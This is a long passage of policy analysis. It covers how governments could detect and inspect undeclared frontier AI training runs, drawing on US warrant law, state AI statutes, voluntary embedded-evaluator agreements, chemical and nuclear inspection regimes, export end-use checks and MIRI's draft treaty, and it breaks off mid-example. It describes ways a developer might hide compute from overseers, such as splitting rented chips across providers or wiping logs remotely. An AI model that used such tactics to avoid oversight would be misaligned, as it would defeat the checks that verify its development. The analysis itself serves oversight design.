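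ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the same maximum fine for breaking the rules, giving a misleading answer and refusing access to a model. A company therefore can't lower its maximum fine by refusing an evaluation, but it may prevent the Commission from discovering something worse. The power in *Article 93* to take a model off the European market could then matter more than the fine, though it would be little threat to a company whose secret model was never on the market.

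### Surprise inspections under the US Constitution

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business who had refused to let in a federal workplace-safety inspector without a warrant. The safety statute did not require a warrant. The inspector, who came in 1975, had told the owner that no one had complained and that the firm had come up in the agency's selection process.

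The Court made administrative warrants, which authorize regulatory inspections, fairly easy to get. For a criminal search, police need probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime in the place they search. For an administrative warrant, an agency can instead show either specific evidence of a violation or that it chose the business under a general and neutral plan. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the business, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

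In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a search of a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners can expect less privacy. Police officers had entered under a state law on dismantling cars and asked for the owner's licence and record book. The owner had neither, and the officers found stolen vehicles. Even in a closely regulated industry, three conditions apply. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, inspecting without a warrant must be necessary, and the law must limit the time, place and scope of inspections to restrict inspectors' discretion.

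The Court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker first. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It did not add hotels, partly because they pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare. If officers suspect that an owner will tamper with a register, they can guard it until a hearing.

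#### Applied to a data centre

An American agency could make a surprise inspection of a data centre to count its chips only if a statute authorized such inspections, because a judge can't create that authority. No federal statute clearly authorizes such inspections for training compute.

If Congress passed one and created a register of 500 data centres, the agency could select 50 at random each year and obtain a warrant for each without evidence against any of them. *Barlow's* would allow this as long as the selection plan was neutral. But an undeclared cluster wouldn't be on the register, so the agency would need specific evidence to search it. The Court has never set a numerical threshold for that evidence. In the earlier example, a judge would probably accept the 47% suspicion left after an exchange of letters more readily than the 15% from a single warning sign. But 15% might be enough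 if the agency had supporting documents, such as an unexplained invoice for 1,250 servers.

Because the judge can hear the agency without the company present, inspectors could arrive with no notice, whereas a host under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have up to 120 hours. This is the greatest practical advantage of domestic law when the evidence is something staff can delete in minutes.

The company could still refuse to comply with the warrant and challenge it in court, which might take days. Under *Patel*, officers may guard a hotel register, so they could presumably also protect a data centre's logs while a judge considers the objection. Guarding the equipment in person would not be enough, because an administrator could erase the logs remotely. The warrant should therefore order the company to suspend any accounts that can do this and to stop automatic deletion. It should also specify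 which records inspectors may read, because the company could otherwise challenge it for exposing customers' private conversations.

To inspect without a warrant, the agency would have to persuade a court that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry. Its best argument would be that large training runs, unlike the hotels in *Patel*, may pose a serious risk to the public. A licensing law with detailed rules would strengthen that argument. But AI has no long history of close supervision, and *Patel* treats this exception to the warrant requirement as narrow. The agency would also struggle to show that searches without a warrant are necessary when a judge can authorise a surprise visit in advance. An inspection programme built on warrants would be much safer legally and would lose little time.

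An American company has no right to remain silent, so a court can compel it to produce records that incriminate it, but an individual engineer may refuse to answer incriminating questions in an interview. EU law gives companies slightly more protection. Since *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), the European Commission may demand facts and documents in a competition case, but may not force a company to admit that it broke the rules.

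Criminal law could deter individuals more than a fine deters their employer. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison. A manager might risk a €600 million fine for the company, but an administrator ordered to wipe the logs would have a strong personal reason to refuse. Arms-control inspectors cannot threaten a government's technicians with a similar penalty.

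### What American statutes let officials demand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a system in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The paper notes that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

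| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model | Similar safety information |
| What officials receive | Reports of serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
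| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law appears to let officials enter a data centre, and neither requires companies to register their clusters or announce a training run before it starts. California's Attorney General can subpoena documents in an investigation, but would need a reason to open one. The rule on internal models is the most useful for finding undeclared work, because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen. A company that left a large secret model out of its summary would be making a false report. Even for the smallest company with this duty, the penalty for one violation would be at most 0.2% of revenue.

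*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to make better use of these laws. Every AI company would log all its computing work and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much went to research, customers and other uses. An outside auditor would check the figures. The company would at first publish them as part of its SB 53 framework, so that a false statement could bring a penalty, and later in its financial disclosures or under a stricter law.

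Dean and Larsen think good auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. But for a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, these could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is above California's threshold. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about computing done outside the company, and recommend that companies explicitly deny it in each disclosure. If investigators later found an outside cluster, they could then prosecute a false statement and not just an omission.

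#### The missing federal statute

The federal government came closest to a reporting rule in 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 101,000 H100s). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, whose text also allowed inspections of premises, but the order required only reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

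Congress hasn't filled the gap. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Trump has issued an executive order on AI, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that it should go further and make testing mandatory, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026).

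Even a mandatory test can be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate frontier models before release. The Center could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. If the Center could evaluate 10 models a year and companies released 20, half would reach the public without a completed test. The Institute notes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might do the work faster than a new industry of private assessors. But an evaluation before release can't reveal a model that its developer never intends to release.

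### Access by consent

American companies have no legal duty to admit inspectors, but they have begun to invite outside evaluators on negotiated terms. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that companies also pledged to work with independent evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

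In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, desks and company equipment in its offices and let them use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements.

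| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Non-public information | Confidential information, and what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
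| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it | How the limits affect the conclusions | The same, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

These evaluators mainly study how models behave, so their agreements were not written to find secret clusters. These agreements are still the best available evidence of what a frontier company will accept voluntarily.

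#### What the redactions remove

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how the redaction terms worked in practice. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe.

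Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the argument. That may be acceptable for a public report, because a company has good reasons to keep its methods from rivals, but an official deciding whether to fine the company needs the evidence itself. Anthropic considers compute and training information, for example, commercially sensitive, and an inspector looking for an undeclared run would need that information. A statute could give inspectors everything and restrict only what they publish.

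OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly does this. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but isn't a government body. Transluce, which takes no payment for the work, acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests.

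#### Whether such evaluators would notice a secret run

Suppose an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo Research evaluator about an unrecorded cluster. Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo had independent proof, under the terms in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the further conditions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose that and explain how it limited the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that OpenAI would be asked to confirm evidence against itself.

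The engineer might also have difficulty speaking to the evaluator. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

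Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is valuable, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but that it falls short of Altman's promise. The restrictions on whom evaluators can talk to probably matter more than the redactions for finding undeclared compute, because redactions can remove only what evaluators have already found.

The blogger SE Gyges rejects the whole model. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged social ties to employees of AI companies and works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms. METR's November report later raised concern in the field about how fast Anthropic was automating its research, which shows that METR can publish uncomfortable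 findings. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, so the objection about revocation still holds.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei wants Congress to turn some of these voluntary arrangements into law. In June Anthropic published a framework for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. It would require independent safety testing and let the government block or delay a model that posed a catastrophic risk, as Quartz (2026) reported. A confidential draft that Politico obtained in October would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models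 blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also face limits on how fast they could use AI to build better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop its successor. The fifth principle is to slow frontier development generally, including by giving government the power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

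A power to block training would make secret clusters more attractive, because a company could no longer avoid the restriction by keeping its model private. Evaluators inside the company's known offices might not discover a cluster rented under another name. The proposal would therefore also need a right to search unregistered sites. The damage threshold in the October draft would be a poor trigger for such a search, since inspectors could not estimate what a hidden model might do before finding it.

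Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposal had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Dave Karpf had raised a related objection in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself under a plan from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

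The rules could favour Anthropic in two ways. First, compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If evaluators, records and legal work cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. Second, a speed limit could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. Amodei acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's position, since a leading company can pull others towards safer practices but also accelerates the field.

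However, the June thresholds would exempt most start-ups, and the rules would bind Anthropic itself. Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, which is some evidence that rivals didn't see it simply as an attack on them. Their response would also be expected if all the largest companies stood to gain.

The charge is stronger against the speed limits than against compulsory inspection. An inspector who can enter any large data centre threatens the leading company at least as much as its competitors, provided that the leading company doesn't choose the inspector. Congress could ensure this by having a public agency appoint and pay the inspectors, select sites under a neutral plan of the kind *Barlow's* allows, and decide when the inspectors' access ends.

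## How a treaty inspection reaches a private company

Before foreign inspectors can enter a private data centre, a treaty must oblige the government to admit them, and a national law must normally oblige the company to let them in. The company did not sign the treaty, so without that law it may be free to turn the inspectors away. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires each member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do.

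A country can join a treaty long before it passes the law that applies the treaty to companies. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass such a law until October 1998. In mid-1999, according to Smithson, Washington still had not declared its industrial chemical plants, which put it in breach. China, France, Germany and Italy had threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until it did. The parties to an AI agreement could avoid this delay by passing their national laws before the agreement takes effect.

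### American rules for a chemical challenge inspection

The American rules are a useful example because they are public and detailed. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deals with the companies. The table follows BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*.

| Stage | What the rules provide |
|---|---|
| Clarification request | The company supplies the relevant information within five working days |
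| Notice of inspection | The government chooses when to tell the company, after the OPCW has named the site |
| Consent | The company answers within four hours |
| Refusal | BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal search warrant |
| Inspection | The inspectors stay for up to 84 hours, with BIS as host and escort |
| Afterwards | The company reports its costs within 90 days and may comment on the inspectors' final report |

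The inspection rules apply even to a company that has never had to declare anything, so they could reach a secret site.

Five working days is a tight limit because the government has only ten days to answer the other state. Suppose the question reaches Washington on a Monday and BIS writes to the company on Wednesday. The company must answer by the following Wednesday and the government must answer by the next day, so officials have about a day to check whether the company's answer is true.

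#### Consent first, then a warrant

Under the U.S. Code, the owner or manager may withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". Wilfully refusing an inspection that the law authorises is unlawful, but since a company may withhold consent, the prohibition presumably matters only once a judge has issued a warrant.

The treaty's timetable leaves the government enough time to go to a judge if a company refuses an inspection. If the government tells the company about the inspection as soon as it learns the location, and the company refuses four hours later, the government still has up to 116 hours to get inspectors into an undeclared site, or about 35 hours for most declared sites. The judge normally hears only the government's side, which saves time.

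However, the government must notify the company before it applies for the warrant, so it cannot surprise the company as it could in an ordinary domestic inspection. An American law for AI inspections should therefore let a judge order the company to preserve its records before anyone asks for consent.

#### A higher standard of proof than the treaty's

A state that demands a challenge inspection has to give its reasons, but the OPCW's Director-General does not judge how convincing they are. If a company in the United States refuses consent, however, the government has to give a judge sworn evidence of probable cause, and the warrant must describe the place and the things to search for. A routine inspection of a declared plant is legally easier to carry out than an inspection of a suspected secret one, because the government needs only an administrative warrant and doesn't have to show that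 it suspects anything.

An accuser with weak evidence could therefore get its inspection approved in The Hague and then lose before a magistrate in California. The accuser also has to rely on the accused government's lawyers. If China suspected an American laboratory, the US Justice Department would have to persuade an American judge that China might be right. The department could present the case badly if the administration didn't want the inspection, and people outside the government might not notice, because the hearing normally excludes the company.

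The notice to the company must include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" that the accuser has supplied. In an AI case, that information might help a company identify the employee who reported it. The word "appropriate" lets officials leave out some details, but an AI law should protect whistleblowers explicitly.

#### Protection for the company

The U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* requires the US National Authority, which handles relations with the OPCW, to authorise every inspection. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors at nearly all sites, but the Code bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from doing so. This is probably because companies would be less willing to admit inspectors if the visit could also lead to a pollution fine. An AI law could similarly exclude officials who investigate copyright or tax.

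The same law exempts financial, personnel and research data from inspection unless the convention requires access to them. This would be a poor model for AI, because a company could describe almost any training log as research data. An AI agreement would have to list the records inspectors may see, so that a national law with this wording could not exclude them.

If an inspector leaks a trade secret, the company can sue in the US Court of Federal Claims. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the company must first produce enough evidence that an inspector or OPCW official was responsible. That could be very difficult if an AI model were stolen, because copying a model leaves the original in place. Compensation also would not get the model back from a rival.

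### When a judge or the president says no

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to give inspectors the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account its constitutional duties on property rights and searches. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. The United States could therefore argue that it had obeyed the treaty even if a judge refused the inspectors a warrant, as long as it offered a serious alternative. For a data centre, the alternative might be the electricity company's records and the chip supplier's invoices. Without the duty to offer one, a government could use a court's refusal as an excuse to leave the suspicion unresolved.

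American law also lets the president deny any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security. The convention contains no such power. A host may protect its military secrets by managing what inspectors see, but it must still let them in. Smithson argues that the American exception negates the duty to accept challenge inspections. She had warned about it before it became law, in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She pointed out there that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules. The objections to those rules came from members of Congress.

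Some Clinton administration officials said the exception was standard wording that no president would ever use. Senator Pete Domenici replied that, if so, it merely invited other countries to copy it. No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide whether to use the exception.

### Nuclear visits and the national-security exclusion

American law on the IAEA's complementary access is easier on the government in one important respect, because an administrative warrant is enough if a company refuses consent. Under the U.S. Code, officials can obtain one if they chose the site under a neutral plan, or if they show probable cause to believe that a required report is wrong or incomplete and that the site contains evidence of the error or omission.

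When the Agency gives two hours' notice or less, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Constitution allows.

These rules would suit a register of AI chips better than they suit chemical registers, because most suspicions would start with a gap between a company's report and other records, which the judge would have to consider. But the penalties are too small. Obstructing a visit can cost up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation. At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, 10,000 H100s rent for $480,000 a day, so the fine would make an illegal run only about 5% more expensive, and a court order to open the building would matter far more.

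The larger weakness is that the United States can exclude anything of direct national-security significance. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) explains that the United States has "sole discretion" over this exclusion, and that the department whose activity is at stake decides. The U.S. Code also bars inspection of any current or former Defense or Energy Department site with that significance.

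The exclusion did little harm in the nuclear field, because the United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons. Washington requested all the Agency's inspections in the country from 1993 until the committee's report, to monitor material it no longer needed for weapons. The inspections' main purpose was political. In 1967 President Johnson had offered to open American civil nuclear plants to inspectors, to show that inspections did not put other countries' industries at a disadvantage. The committee considered this offer critical to winning over West Germany and Japan.

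An AI agreement might gain something similar if the leading countries accepted the same paperwork and visits as everyone else. But a similar exclusion would do far more damage in an AI agreement, because the leading countries would be the main suspects.

#### What would happen if others copied these exceptions

Suppose a country has 50 large clusters and excludes five from inspection because they do military work. Inspectors may visit the other 45 whenever they like, but a government that wanted to break the agreement would put the forbidden run in one of the excluded five, where those visits would not find it. AI companies also sell to armed forces, so a government could claim that almost any frontier cluster has national-security significance.

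Some evidence suggests that governments copy each other's exceptions. According to Smithson, two governments told the head of the OPCW that they would follow American law in banning inspectors from sending chemical samples abroad for analysis. Russia and South Korea repeated, almost word for word, the American reasons for limiting how inspectors tag and sample munitions. Smithson gives no example of a country copying the power to refuse a whole inspection, but the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reported supporters' concern that the American exceptions could give other nations an excuse.

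Excluding inspectors completely may also be unnecessary. According to Tucker (2002), *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the British official John Walker concluded from practice inspections at British government sites that no building is too sensitive to allow inspectors some form of access. This would be harder to apply to a classified data centre, where the computers that inspectors need to examine are themselves secret, but inspectors could at least measure the electricity going in.

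An AI agreement could therefore let governments restrict how inspectors check a military cluster, but not whether they check it. It could also limit how much computing power each country may exclude, though that limit would have to be quite low. At 40% of their rated speed, 3,000 H100s perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵, but about 3.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. If governments could exclude many more chips than that, the exceptions would largely defeat the agreement's purpose.

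### When the chips, their owner and their user are in different countries

The American chemical rules let the owner, operator, occupant or person in charge of a site consent to an inspection. In a data centre, one company might own the building, another the chips, and a third might rent the chips to train a model. The building's owner could let inspectors into the hall, but might have no right to open a tenant's locked racks and no password for the computers.

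The simplest rule would make the country that hosts the chips responsible for giving inspectors access. The main cases would then work as follows.

| Case | Who must admit inspectors | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud capacity | The country where the chips are | The customer's code and records, perhaps abroad |
| Foreign-owned data centre | The country where the chips are | Records at the parent company's headquarters |
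| Chips in a third country | That country, if it has joined the agreement | Everything, if it has not joined |
| Military or state-owned cluster | The government that controls it | Whatever that government classifies |

Rented capacity is hard to inspect because the provider may know only how many chips a customer used and for how long. Suppose a company rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days from each of three providers in three countries. Each provider supplies about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold. If the customer uses all 6,000 chips for one training run, the total is about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. Inspectors could visit all three data centres and find nothing reportable unless they compared notes or saw the customer's records.

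The customer's own country would therefore have to help, even if it has no suspicious chips. Some countries already have laws that reach abroad. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, a court can compel cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. But that law serves American criminal investigations. An AI agreement would have to require countries to obtain such records for foreign inspectors, and include a rule for cases where the country with the data centre forbids their export.

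Foreign ownership need not keep inspectors out. The U.S. law on nuclear inspections defines "person" broadly enough to include foreign governments and their agencies. A similar AI law could cover a data centre in Texas owned by a foreign state company. But if the company kept its logs and senior engineers in its home country, inspectors in Texas could count the chips but might not learn what the chips had computed.

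A third country hosting the chips may have no secrets of its own to protect. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, Malaysia might be fairly willing to admit inspectors, although it would have to consider whether foreign customers would leave. If Malaysia had not joined the agreement, it would not be obliged to give anyone access. An accuser could then ask the customer's government for records, or put pressure on Malaysia through its chip supply.

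The domestic legal question is simpler for military clusters, because a government doesn't need a warrant to let inspectors into its own building. The BIS rules on challenge inspections exclude US government facilities, but the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any place under a member's jurisdiction or control, including places on foreign soil. A request to inspect a site abroad must also name the country where the site is. Tucker mentions that Cuba had accused the United States of breaking the convention at the US naval base in Guantánamo Bay. If that base were inspected under the convention, the United States would be the inspected state, although the base is in Cuba. An AI agreement would need the same rule to cover military clusters at bases abroad.

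### Access as a condition of trade

American officials already inspect foreign companies without a treaty like the chemical convention. In an end-use check, BIS visits a company that buys or wants to buy American technology to confirm that it is a genuine customer and uses the goods as promised. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* describes checks both before BIS grants an export licence and after delivery. The later checks can happen even if the goods did not need a licence.

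The company can refuse a check, but it then risks losing its supply of American goods. BIS may put it on the Unverified List, which is for companies whose reliability BIS could not confirm. Anyone selling to a listed company must first obtain a signed statement in which the company agrees to cooperate with checks, according to FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List*. BIS may next move the company to the Entity List. Companies on that list need a licence for many American goods, and BIS often refuses to grant one.

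A company can't always let inspectors in, even if it is willing. In China, US export control officials need permission from the commerce ministry, which before October 2022 had not allowed a check for more than two years. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes the timetable that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then set. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days, the company goes on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without cooperation, BIS can begin moving it to the Entity List.

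WSGR's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022) points out that a company faces these restrictions even if only its government is to blame. When BIS announced the policy, it also added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List, including China's largest maker of flash memory. The policy is hard on innocent companies, but it gives them a strong reason to lobby their governments.

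The policy seems to have worked. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the following year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) that the ministry's attitude had changed before and that the test was how long the improvement would last.

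Even with cooperation, officers do post-delivery checks on less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year, according to the Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal auditor. If each shipment had a 1% chance of being checked, a smuggler who diverted ten shipments would have about a 10% chance of having at least one checked. Officers don't choose at random, so they may do better than this. But a check can also fail to detect diversion, as the case of the replica servers shows.

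A chip-exporting country could use the same method for AI by selling chips only to buyers who agree to later inspections. It could do this before any treaty existed, and in countries that would never join one. The exporter would have leverage only while the buyer wanted more chips, parts or support from it, so the method would have little effect on a company that could buy enough chips at home. It also gives access only to the exporting country, so China can't use American export licences to inspect an American laboratory.

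### Whose refusal it is

A government and a company have different duties and fears, so an accuser needs to know which of them is keeping the inspectors out.

| | State | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | A treaty it has joined | National law, or a condition of trade |
| Secrets at risk | Military projects, intelligence work, national computing capacity | Trained models, research methods, customers' data |
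| Means of pressure | Diplomacy, sanctions, suspension of its treaty rights | Court orders, fines, prosecution, loss of supplies |
| Speed | Days if it cooperates, months or years if it obstructs | Hours or days once a judge has issued a warrant |
| Remedy against abuse | A complaint to the treaty's council | An appeal, or a claim for damages |

A company and its government share an interest in refusing an inspection when the company's secrets also matter to the state. A government may see its leading AI laboratory as a strategic asset and worry that a rival wants its methods, and it may also use the laboratory for classified work. Even in ordinary times, the US Bureau of Industry and Security aims both to show that the United States complies with the Chemical Weapons Convention and to protect companies' confidential information as far as possible. A violation that both the company and the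 government want to hide is the hardest for outsiders to expose, because the officials who should obtain the warrant are helping the company.

Sometimes a company is more willing to accept an inspection than its government is. A Chinese buyer that needs American parts may want an end-use check that its government forbids. The American chemical industry supported inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and, according to Smithson, did not ask for the exceptions that Congress added. An AI company might welcome an inspection that let it keep selling abroad.

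A government can also accuse a company on its own territory. If it discovers that the company has secretly trained a forbidden model, it has good reason to expose the company before other countries blame the state. It can first send its own inspectors, unannounced and with a warrant, and then invite foreign inspectors to confirm the result. Romania's new government did something similar in 1992, when it asked for an inspection of its predecessor's nuclear work.

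From abroad, these situations can look alike because inspectors may be denied entry in each. An AI agreement could make them easier to tell apart by requiring the host government to report when it asked for the company's consent, when it applied for a warrant and what the judge decided. If the government applied promptly and lost, it might still meet its obligations by offering other evidence. If it never applied, the other parties could treat the company's refusal as the government's own.

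## Proposed procedures for AI agreements, tested on a worked case

Few proposals for international limits on AI training specify what happens in the days after one government accuses another of breaking the limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found challenge inspections in six. MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, appears to have the most detailed procedure.

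The draft is meant to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI set the limit low to leave a margin of safety in case algorithms improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

### What an accuser could do under the draft

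An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily work. Articles X and XI set out the procedure for handling suspected violations.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Concern (Article XI) | A government notifies the suspect, the Council and the Director-General | The suspect acknowledges it within 36 hours |
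| Clarification (Article XI) | The suspect explains the matter | 5 days |
| Decision to inspect (Article X) | Every Council member must agree | None |
| Access (Article X) | The host opens the site | 24 hours after the decision |
| Finding of a violation (Article XI) | The Council can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions | None |

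The accuser and the host must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. A government can apparently request an inspection without first asking for clarification, because Article X does not require it to wait.

MIRI allows five days for clarification, half the chemical convention's ten, because digital developments spread quickly, and says that even five may be too long. During the 24 hours before access, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Searching people, which chemical inspectors may not do, would make it harder to carry out a model on a pocket-sized drive. Article X does not specify how long inspectors may stay or which records they may read.

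The larger weakness is that either the United States or China can block the Council's vote. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese cluster, China would have to agree to the inspection and, if inspectors found the cluster, agree that it had broken the rules. Either country could also protect a friendly third country this way, or delay, since the Council has no deadline.

The veto matters most for undeclared clusters, which are the main reason to have challenge inspections. It would do less damage at declared clusters, where the draft requires continuous monitoring, initially by on-site inspectors.

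*Article X*, an alternative text on the If Anyone Builds It website, requires only a majority of the Council to approve an inspection. On a council of two, a majority is both members, so this rule would change nothing until the Council grew. On a council of five, a member under suspicion would need two allies to block an inspection. MIRI's *Summary* says that the Council might "perhaps ultimately" consist of only the United States and China, in which case a majority rule would never help.

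MIRI gives the two countries so much control on the grounds that no agreement can work without them. That is probably true, and a weaker procedure that both accept may be better if neither would sign a stronger one. However, under the INF Treaty and START I, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the right to refuse inspections at listed sites.

#### Protective Actions

Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement allows a state to take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These include sabotaging the work by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military means. Except in emergencies, the state should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended, and the other parties promise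 not to retaliate.

An accuser would need China's consent to inspect a Chinese data centre, but would not need permission from China or the Council to bomb it. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but if the attacker is a member, it could veto any finding against itself.

MIRI argues that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that an explicit rule deters violators better and allows limits on force. It kept the deadlines short, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting. But the ruling itself has no deadline, so a government could wait indefinitely.

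### Ten thousand chips against the deadlines

Suppose a state secretly starts a training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of their rated speed. Each day they perform

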